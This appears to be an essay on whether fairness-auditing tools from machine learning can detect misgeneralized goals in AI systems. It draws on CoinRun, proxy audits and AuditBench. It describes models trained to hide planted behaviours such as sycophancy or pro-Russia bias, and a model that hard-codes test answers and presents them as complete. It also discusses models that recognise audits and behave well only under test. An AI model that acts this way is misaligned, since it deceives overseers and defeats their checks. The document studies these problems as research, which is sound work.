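# Whether Fairness Tools from Machine Learning Work as Alignment Techniques

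## Fairness tools, misgeneralized goals and what transfer would require

Fairness research in machine learning studies how automated decisions come to depend on protected attributes (characteristics such as race or sex that should not affect the decision) and how to find and correct that dependence. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended. The two fields developed largely separately, but both deal with models that score well in training by relying on the wrong thing. Fairness researchers have built tools for this problem. It is less clear whether those tools work on a capable system that has learned the wrong goal, and the answer may differ by tool.

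### A lender and a video game

Suppose a bank trains a model on its old loans to predict which applicants will repay. The inputs are income, debts, employment and postcode, but not race. In many cities, people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, so postcode correlates with race. Suppose also that the bank's poorer neighbourhoods have had more defaults. A model that relies on postcode will do well on the old loans, but it will also reject some solvent applicants because of where they live, and most of them may belong to one racial group. Postcode is then a proxy, a quantity that correlates with the one that matters and is used in its place. Here the proxy is an input, but a proxy can also be the target of training.

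The alignment example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

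That result rules out "get the coin" as the agent's goal but leaves at least two others, "run right" and "go to the end wall". To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different wrong objective in the same training run. It assigned the highest value to standing at the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

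Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm. Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it mostly collected coins by running into them by accident. The failure was easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and for Shah and colleagues, scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training in the changed levels, where it received no reward information. All of these fixes required someone to move the coin, and therefore to know that its position needed to vary.

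### What counts as a misgeneralized goal

A misgeneralized goal differs from the intended goal but produced the same behaviour in training, and the system pursues it competently in new situations. Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, makes it do the task well there. They call its behaviour consistent with a task if, without any tuning, what it does can be viewed as performing that task well. The goal has misgeneralized when, in the new setting, the model is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other task and not with the intended one. This definition does not require the model to want anything or to store a goal internally.

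Goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary breakdown in that the agent remains competent. One of Shah and colleagues' agents learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was simple incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as faithfully and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random because it pursued the wrong goal skilfully.

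Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction using probabilities. They compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be under a fixed, unoptimized policy. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was goal-driven, and 0.07 for an agent that had merely memorised its moves. They acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable outside small grids. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never say how low the reward must fall before the behaviour counts as a failure.

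A misgeneralized goal also differs from a wrongly specified reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites a well-known case of a wrongly specified reward, in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game and the agent circled around the point-scoring targets without ever finishing the race. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by whether the agent does well by the reward it was given, as the boat-racing agent did and the CoinRun agent does not. The lender can fail in either way. If the bank trains its model to copy the approvals of prejudiced loan officers, the model does what it was trained to do, but the target itself is prejudiced. If the bank trains it on actual repayment and the model learns to rely on postcode when the applicant's finances would have served as well, the case is closer to CoinRun.

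In real systems it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned "give an informative answer" from questions where informative answers did no harm, but they leave the case open. OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so the human ratings may have favoured answers like this one.

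### Why the training score cannot settle it

In both examples, two features agree across the training data, so the model gets the same training score whichever one it relies on.

Shah and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, in which an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that give the flights she chose the highest scores. Both times, Alice took the only non-stop flight, which happened to fly at night. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain her two choices equally well, and an assistant that learns them will seek out expensive night flights. Her dislike of stops decided both choices, so they gave almost no evidence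 about the other two weights. Many credit scorecards are weighted sums of this kind.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between the intended objective *U* and another objective *U′* if, under every condition used in training, the same behaviour is optimal for both. If pursuing *U′* leads to very poor results by the standard of *U* somewhere outside training, then any training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce one that pursues *U′*. The lemma doesn't establish how likely this outcome is, only that the training score does not prevent it. Resolving the ambiguity requires new situations, a preference for one kind of solution over another, or a look inside the model.

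Which feature an agent learns to pursue depends on details that nobody yet predicts well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, and in their mazes the agents usually favoured shape over colour. The order of training also mattered. Agents continued to value features they had learned to value in a first stage, even after a second stage that did not reward those features.

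Language models show the same ambiguity. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, gave models multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. On a test with shuffled answers, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, barely above chance, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then picked A anyway, so they could still solve the problems. Some larger models under the same reward kept solving the problems, so the ambiguity does not always lead to a wrong goal.

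The lender may have to give up accuracy to stop using postcode, because postcode may carry real information about repayment that the other inputs lack. In CoinRun, an agent that seeks the coin scores just as well in training as one that runs right, so designers can prefer it without losing training performance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) separates these two situations. In the first, the best predictor on the training distribution necessarily includes the spurious association. In the second, many different predictors do equally well in training and behave differently only in deployment. Fairness tools have to handle both, often with some loss of accuracy. A misgeneralized goal of the CoinRun kind belongs to the second situation, so fixing it should sacrifice less performance, provided somebody finds it.

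### The tools

A proxy-variable audit of the lender's model looks for inputs, such as postcode, that reveal an applicant's race, and measures how far decisions depend on them. A disparate impact test checks whether favourable outcomes are markedly more common for one group than another, regardless of the intention behind the decision rule. A paired test compares the decisions on two applications that differ in only one respect. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same had the applicant's race been different, so checking it involves working out what else in the application, such as postcode, would also have changed. Feature removal removes the unwanted attribute, or traces of it, from the data or the model's internal representations. Worst-group training improves the model's performance on whichever group it serves worst, whereas ordinary training improves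 average performance. A datasheet is a structured record of why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it should be used for.

### Is unfairness an alignment problem?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call fairness and bias problems "fundamentally alignment problems". They compare a reward function to a contract because neither can cover every contingency, so gaps between what the designer wrote and what people value are routine. They define an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. This includes a hiring model that should separate applicants by ability but separates them by sex or race. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) takes a similar view from economics and treats value alignment as a class of coordination problem that is not unique to AI.

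The argument is sound for faults in the reward, but the CoinRun agent's reward was correct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention differences between training and deployment as one source of accidents, but they mainly establish that unfairness is related to wrongly specified rewards. It does not follow that a tool for finding unfairness will find a misgeneralized goal.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, also stress the continuity between fairness and alignment. They describe biased algorithms as a case of "social value misalignment" and treat the question of which values a system should serve as common to both fields. They add that AI systems have enough freedom of action that we can ask a new kind of question about them, such as whether a system is caring. The answer concerns a standing disposition, "a set of counterfactual truths about what an agent would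 do". Such a disposition is harder to audit than a bank model's past decisions, which a regulator can count, because it also covers decisions the system has not yet faced.

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) distinguish two kinds of misalignment. They call it strategic when the learner changes the world in the course of maximising its reward, and agnostic when harm follows only later, as a side effect of deployment. This distinction would put the lender in a different category from many alignment worries. They prove that learning from a fixed dataset is never strategic, because the learner's choices do not alter which examples come up, and so a judge who looks at the state of the world sees the same thing whatever the model does. For reinforcement learning in a simulator, they show that a human can certify the result by inspecting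 random runs. If about 300 runs all look acceptable, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. They regard reinforcement learning in the real world as unsafe.

Neither result covers the two examples. The judge in the proof sees the applicants and whether they repay, but not the model's decisions, so a lender that refused every Black applicant would still pass. In a simulator where the coin is always on the right, a human would approve all 300 runs of an agent that isn't pursuing the coin. The harm appears only when conditions differ from those in the simulator, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues classify such harm as a side effect, which they place outside the scope of their work.

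Their distinction is still a useful hint of where the analogy might fail. Researchers developed fairness tools for models that do not react to being audited. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not mean deception by "strategic", and a model that detects an audit and behaves well until it ends need not have changed the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's "strongly strategic" systems are closer to this case, since they might manipulate humans or rewrite their own reward functions. A tool that works on the lender could fail on such a system for reasons unrelated to proxies.

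Few researchers have tested whether fairness tools transfer to misgeneralized goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety by how far each engaged with the other field, and found that 95.4% did not engage with it in substance. Only 59 papers brought the two fields' problems together constructively, and none of those dealt with technical robustness, the category closest to misgeneralized goals. A language model did most of the sorting, and the ethics papers come from two conferences, which leaves out fairness papers published at general machine learning venues, but the gap is too wide for these limits to account for it.

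Work that connects the two fields mostly has aims other than detecting misgeneralized goals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) argues that each community's tools can solve the other's problems. Safety researchers' methods for reading a model's internals could deepen the audits that ethics researchers call for, and participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to shape it, could give substance to the "human values" that safety researchers want AI systems to follow. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score another model's answers during training. This makes alignment training fairer to different groups of people, which is a separate task from using a fairness tool to discover that a system has the wrong goal.

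### Four questions for every tool

Each fairness tool has to answer the same four questions before it can count as an alignment technique.

1. Does a working counterpart exist? A resemblance on paper is not enough. Somebody must have built the alignment version and tried it on a system whose fault was known, or at least checkable. Success in a maze also counts for less than success on a large language model.

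2. What must the auditor know beforehand? It may be the feature, a causal model, the training data or the model's weights. Anti-discrimination law hands the bank's auditor a list of protected attributes. Nobody has such a list for goals. Shah and colleagues note that countless facts stay fixed throughout training, and they imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants and goes on booking them during it. Sometimes knowing the feature is no help either. Friedl and colleagues describe a model trained on correct labels to judge whether code works. It may have learned to report the truth, or to report what a human engineer would say. The two come apart only on code whose faults the engineer cannot see, and there the engineer cannot mark the answers.

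3. Does it reveal a goal, or only a surface bias? Shah and colleagues' definition is generous here. They count a skin-cancer classifier that responds to rulers in the photograph as having a misgeneralized goal, and likewise a notorious "criminality" classifier that may only have detected whether people were smiling. A stricter reading is more useful for comparing tools: a surface bias ties a feature to an output, while a goal lets one predict what the system will do when the usual route is closed or the choice is new. Mishra and colleagues found a clear surface bias when they gave one of their models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. The wall that the CoinRun agent ran through told Langosco and colleagues something closer to a goal. So did Brown and Young's finding that a single score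 per object predicted which of two objects an agent would more often reach in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting.

4. Does it still work on a system that can recognise a test? The lender has no idea that audits exist. Shah and colleagues ask the reader to compare two highly capable systems, one that does its task as intended and one that pursues something else but knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. In training the two act identically. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell or the tendency to suspect that it is being tested, could carry that good conduct into an audit, and so could one that merely does whatever it believes the grader rewards. Tools that judge a system by its behaviour under test are exposed to this. Tools that work on the training data, or on the model's internals, may be less so, though Shah and colleagues warn that a deceptive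 model might learn to fool the second kind as well.

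## Proxy-variable audits

For simple models, researchers have an exact definition of using a proxy, such as postcode for race, and an algorithm that checks for it. They have built looser versions for language models. Whether these tools help with misgeneralized goals depends partly on where the proxy enters the model.

### Proxy inputs and proxy targets

A proxy input is a variable the model uses that stands in for a protected attribute, as postcode does for race. A proxy target is what the model learns to predict in place of the quantity of interest.

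The best-known proxy target comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for limited places in programmes that provide extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one such tool at an academic medical centre. It predicted future medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Spending relative to need differs by race because access to care is unequal. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so they cost more.

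Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to get into the programme than white patients with the same medical need. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these figures. Predicting a more direct measure of need made the scores fairer and more accurate. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers cautioned that their findings might not apply to other implementations.

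The health tool predicted spending, which was the wrong target, so more accurate predictions would not have helped the patients. This makes it similar to the boat-racing agent, whereas the lender that learns from actual repayment is similar to the CoinRun agent.

Proxy targets therefore correspond to misspecified rewards, and both need a new target. Proxy inputs correspond to misgeneralized goals, and both need different training data or a change to the model, but this correspondence is looser. A fairness auditor looks for features, such as postcode, that correlate with a known forbidden one, such as race. An alignment auditor has to look for features that correlate with the only one that should matter, as the right-hand wall did with the coin in CoinRun, and there may be any number of these.

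Misgeneralization in one model can also become a misspecified reward for another. Suppose a reward model learns to favour long answers because the good answers in its training data happened to be long, making length a proxy input. When developers use that reward model to train an assistant, the preference for length becomes part of the assistant's target, so the assistant is rewarded for padding its answers. An auditor who examined only the assistant would diagnose a misspecified reward and miss the reward model's misgeneralization.

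### What it means to use a proxy

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by splitting a model into a component and everything else. The component can be any intermediate calculation, such as a check on whether the applicant's postcode is on a certain list. Its output feeds into the rest of the model, which produces the decision. The model uses a proxy for race if a component's association with race and its influence on the decision both exceed thresholds that the auditor sets.

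They measure association by

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where X is the component's output and Z is the protected attribute. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The result is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. Prediction has to work in both directions for a score of 1. If one direction were enough, almost every model would fail the audit, because with enough inputs someone could nearly always work out an applicant's race from all of them together.

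Influence is the probability that a decision changes when the auditor replaces the component's output for one applicant with its output for a randomly chosen applicant and keeps everything else the same.

An example from Datta and colleagues shows why the definition covers components as well as decisions. A bank favours applicants from white postcodes, but disguises this by also offering loans to people from Black postcodes who have little interest in borrowing and are less likely to accept. Suppose the bank approves keen borrowers from two white postcodes and reluctant ones from two Black postcodes, and that half of each group is keen. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, so comparing outcomes reveals no disparity. But the component that sorts postcodes by race has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5 on the decision. A bank that approved everyone from one white and one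 Black postcode would also have equal approval rates, but its postcode check would have no association with race.

Datta and colleagues also prove that this reliance on the model's inner steps is unavoidable. They list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have, one of which is that a model whose inputs are independent of race cannot be using a proxy for it. No definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can have all four, because a proxy's effect can cancel out in the overall function. Their own definition therefore depends on how the model is written as a program. This result is an early reason to doubt alignment audits that observe only behaviour.

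### An audit of the lender

Suppose half of the lender's applicants are Black and half are white. The auditor needs the model's full program and a set of applications that includes each applicant's race, even though the model never uses it.

The auditor's software goes through every component of the program. One component checks whether the applicant lives in the east of the city. Half of the applicants do, and 80% of those are Black, compared with 20% of the rest. The uncertainty in each variable given the other is then 0.72 bits and the joint uncertainty is 1.72 bits, which gives an association of 1 − 1.44/1.72, or about 0.16. This is low for a feature that identifies race correctly four times out of five, because the measure drops steeply as soon as a proxy is imperfect.

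The next step is to measure influence. Suppose income and debts determine the outcome of 70% of applications and the postcode check determines the other 30%. A randomly chosen second applicant lives on the other side of the city half the time, so the influence is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the auditor has set both thresholds at 0.1, the software flags the component.

A person then has to judge whether this use is acceptable, because the law excuses some proxies as a business necessity. Datta and colleagues give an example from Japanese credit data on 125 people. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test was whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness was more strongly associated with gender than the model's decisions were (0.020 against 0.005), but a lender has an obvious reason to consider it.

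If the use is unacceptable, the repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the component's association or influence down to the threshold.

Datta and colleagues ran the whole procedure on census records of about 48,000 people, treating an income above $50,000 as an approved loan. Again they removed gender before training. The first question in the resulting tree was about relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that question and replaced a later one about education. This change greatly reduced the influence of relationship status on the decision. An auditor who checked only that gender was missing from the inputs would have passed the original model.

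For models that fit the method, such as linear models, decision trees and random forests, the algorithm finds every component that meets the definition and no others. It can still miss a proxy that consists of many separate components with little influence each. Neural networks are a much larger limitation. They could in principle be written in the same form, but Datta and colleagues say the programs would be prohibitively large and would need new methods of abstraction.

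Even a version of the audit that worked on neural networks would not have identified the agent's goal in CoinRun from the training levels. The coin was always next to the wall, so any component that tracks the wall is equally associated with the coin. Measuring the component's influence would not show which one it tracks, because it is influential in either case. The auditor would need levels with the coin somewhere else, and anyone who thought of making those could find the goal by watching where the agent went. Datta and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their conclusions are only as good as the match between the dataset and the world.

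### Unmentioned proxies in language models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) audits language models by changing the input and observing whether the decision changes, without examining the models' internals. Its automated pipeline searches for factors that shift a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

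The pipeline first generates its own candidate concepts. Software sorts the task's inputs, such as loan applications, into 10 clusters of similar texts and selects three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing the audited model's decisions, and proposes concepts that could plausibly matter, such as religion or a formal tone. It also writes instructions for adding each concept to an application and for removing it. A language model follows these instructions to produce pairs of applications that should differ only in that concept. Another model rejects concepts whose pairs differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.

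The model under audit then decides on both applications in each pair. Pairs where it approves both or rejects both are no evidence of an effect, so the analysis uses only the pairs where the decision flips. A concept that makes no difference should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split, usually with the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. A split of 70 to 30 gives 16, and chance alone would produce a result that extreme about six times in 100,000.

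Anyone who tests enough concepts will find some uneven splits by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, the threshold for each is 0.1%.

In the last check, a language model reads the written reasoning in the pairs that flipped and judges whether each response cites the concept as a factor. If more than 30% of them do, the pipeline drops the concept, since someone reading the reasoning could have noticed it. Calling the concept irrelevant also counts as citing it, so the pipeline is lenient towards models that discuss demographics openly. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' backgrounds in its reasoning, which is partly why the pipeline flagged it less often.

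Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from five developers on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In hiring, the unmentioned concepts changed acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The largest effects in loans and admissions were about 6 points, though some loan effects were as small as 1.5. Earlier researchers had found larger racial and gender effects by hand on the same résumés, but the models they tested gave no written reasoning, which seems to reduce such effects.

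In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion, over 2,500 applications. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across all pairs where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

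The pipeline also did well on biases that were planted deliberately. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote biases into one model's instructions, telling it either to hide them or to state them openly. The pipeline detected 85% of the hidden biases and correctly dropped all the open ones. The individual effects in the main experiment are less certain than this suggests, because about a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The overall pattern is stronger, since all 22 gender effects they tallied favoured women and all 21 race and ethnicity effects favoured the minority group.

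That pattern is the closest thing to a goal in the results. Someone who knew it could predict the direction of a gender effect in a new decision task with some confidence. The effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing did not carry over consistently between tasks, so they look like surface biases. The gender effects could come from a general preference for female applicants, but Arcuschin and colleagues point out that changing a name may also introduce other differences, such as making the applicant unusual for the occupation. Repeatedly testing the same single decision cannot show what a model would do to bring about an outcome if the easy way of doing so were blocked.

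### Nobody supplies the list of wrong goals

Datta and colleagues' algorithm requires someone to specify the protected attribute first. American law lists these attributes for banks and gives some guidance on which proxies a lender may justify using. An auditor looking for misgeneralized goals has no such list and no settled rule for deciding which departures from the intended goal matter.

Arcuschin and colleagues partly solve this by generating the list. Their pipeline proposed Spanish fluency and formal writing without anyone suggesting them, and a legal list would have included neither. But the pipeline can only test what its language model proposes from a sample of inputs. Such a sample is useful for finding attributes that vary between applications, but it is little help in finding conditions that were the same in every one. For example, no sample of the training requests to Shah and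 colleagues' scheduling assistant would have suggested a pandemic as a condition to test.

Under the Bonferroni correction, lengthening the list of candidates from 20 to 20,000 only about doubles the number of flips a real effect needs to stand out. The amount of computation grows faster, because each candidate needs its own pairs of inputs. The harder problem is getting the right candidate onto the list, and more testing of the wrong ones doesn't help with that.

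### Searching without a list

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an investigator can find a fault without knowing what kind of fault to look for. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, are visible in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. They then trained all 56 models not to admit to their behaviour.

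The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each target at length and then made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if another language model judged any guess correct. They ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the target continues outside the usual chat format. The next two tools also used a second model to produce large numbers of unusual prompts, and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat. The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

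Tools that read or alter the target's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, did worse than the best tools that used only prompts. On the group of targets that suited them best, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool altered the activations to make the target more honest, and overall success with it fell to 22.3%. These targets often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads. Models trained more robustly against disclosure were generally harder to audit, and on the hardest group no tool improved much on chat.

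The investigator often had the evidence it needed but still failed to form the right hypothesis. One target hard-codes the answers to test cases when it cannot solve a programming problem, then presents the result as a complete solution. An interpretability tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than generating the right one.

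In a fairness audit, a legal list of protected attributes tells the auditor what to look for. The investigator in AuditBench had to guess, and with the best tool it missed the fault 42% of the time, even though it had 10 guesses per run and a fault was certain to exist. A stronger investigator would probably do better, since many of the failures came from using tools badly or misreading their output. But the auditor of a real system does not know whether there is a fault to find, and nobody can confirm which guess is correct.

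### From planted habits to learned goals

Finding a planted habit is weak evidence that an auditor could find a goal a model learned by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, so their targets may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. The best tool's results support this worry. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but its advantage was modest on targets that had learned from example conversations. Having a model continue plain text is a good way to recover documents from its training. Nobody writes training documents describing a misgeneralized goal, so an auditor could not find one this way.

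The planted behaviours also have short descriptions, and their designers knew how to provoke them. Sheshadri and colleagues created scenarios to confirm that every target had its behaviour. By contrast, an investigator limited to CoinRun's training levels could have watched the agent for any length of time without learning its goal.

The planted behaviours may be harder to uncover in one respect, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their targets not to confess. Before that training, many of the targets readily described their behaviour when asked. A model that acquired a misgeneralized goal by accident might be equally open, if it could describe the goal at all. AuditBench cannot be used to test this, because all of its targets were trained to have their behaviours.

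Audits are also harder when a capable model can recognise them. Datta and colleagues assume that the bank cooperates, and say that someone could defeat their method by writing the model to disguise its components. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, a model that detected signs of a test could treat both versions of an application impartially, which would hide the effect. The paired applications offer some protection, and more than an open-ended interrogation like the one in AuditBench, because each application looks ordinary when read alone.

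### Reading goals from activations

Looking inside the model might avoid both problems, if a goal left a readable trace before it affected behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer tool, not included in AuditBench, that translates activations into English. One model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. No one has to supply a list of concepts. On a different benchmark, where agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without access to the model's training data. When Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases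 where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

Later work complicates these results. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that good reconstruction cannot guarantee true descriptions, because the two models could use words in a private sense and still reconstruct the activation perfectly. In an experiment close to a proxy audit, he looked at whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A simple classifier could find this information in the activations, but monitors reading the English descriptions recovered little of it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved the tool's performance on several auditing tasks, including one about misleading hints, and reduced its false claims. They found that longer training could make it worse at some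 of these tasks.

Lindsey (2026) says the need for such tools is growing in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 2026 account of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so auditors who rely on that reasoning may miss more. The team has nevertheless moved away from trying to break a network down fully into understandable parts, in favour of work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). An audit in Datta and colleagues' sense would require a full breakdown, so such audits are unlikely to be possible for large language models soon. Tools that read activations already help to catch problems that other monitoring misses, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to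 be the main safeguard.

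## Disparate impact testing

A disparate impact test looks only at outcomes, so it needs no access to a model's internals.

### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact testing comes from American employment law. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements applied to everyone but excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that such a practice can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits employment discrimination, even if the employer did not mean to discriminate.

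The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a federal rule in force since July 21, rejects disparate impact liability in credit. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit against the rule. Title VII still allows disparate impact claims in employment, but in June 2026 the Justice Department called the federal guidelines on them unconstitutional and said that employers need only show that a hiring practice serves a valid business purpose.

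The US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures contain the four-fifths rule. An auditor divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, and a result below 0.8 is a warning sign. If an employer selects 35% of one group and 50% of the most selected group, the ratio is 0.70, which fails, and the employer would have had to select at least 40% of the first group to pass.

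A low ratio can also be due to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a disparity only if it also passes a test of statistical significance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group, selection rates of 35% and 50% give a z of 2.15. With 20 in each group, the same rates still have a ratio of 0.70, but z is only 0.96.

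Disparate impact testing is useful for alignment mainly because it needs no theory of motive. Researchers who disagree about whether a model has goals can still count what it does and to whom. The drawback is that a model can treat groups equally for bad reasons. Datta and colleagues' example of a bank that sorted postcodes by race would pass the test because the bank approved half of each group.

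### Averages can hide a disparity

Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Y's rate divided by X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 130 of 500 (26%) | 154 of 500 (30.8%) | 1.18 |

Group Y fares worse in each job but better overall, because most of its members applied for job A, which has a higher acceptance rate. An auditor who saw only the totals would see group X as worse off, and X's ratio of 0.84 passes the test.

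Testing each job separately leaves less data for each comparison. The disparity is significant for job A (z = 2.76) but not for job B (z = 1.37), where the auditor could not rule out chance even though the ratio is just as bad.

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, June 2026) reports that real hiring tools can also pass audits while disadvantaging Black and Asian applicants for particular roles. The evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. A single vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applicants by having them play online games, then recommended some of them to the employer.

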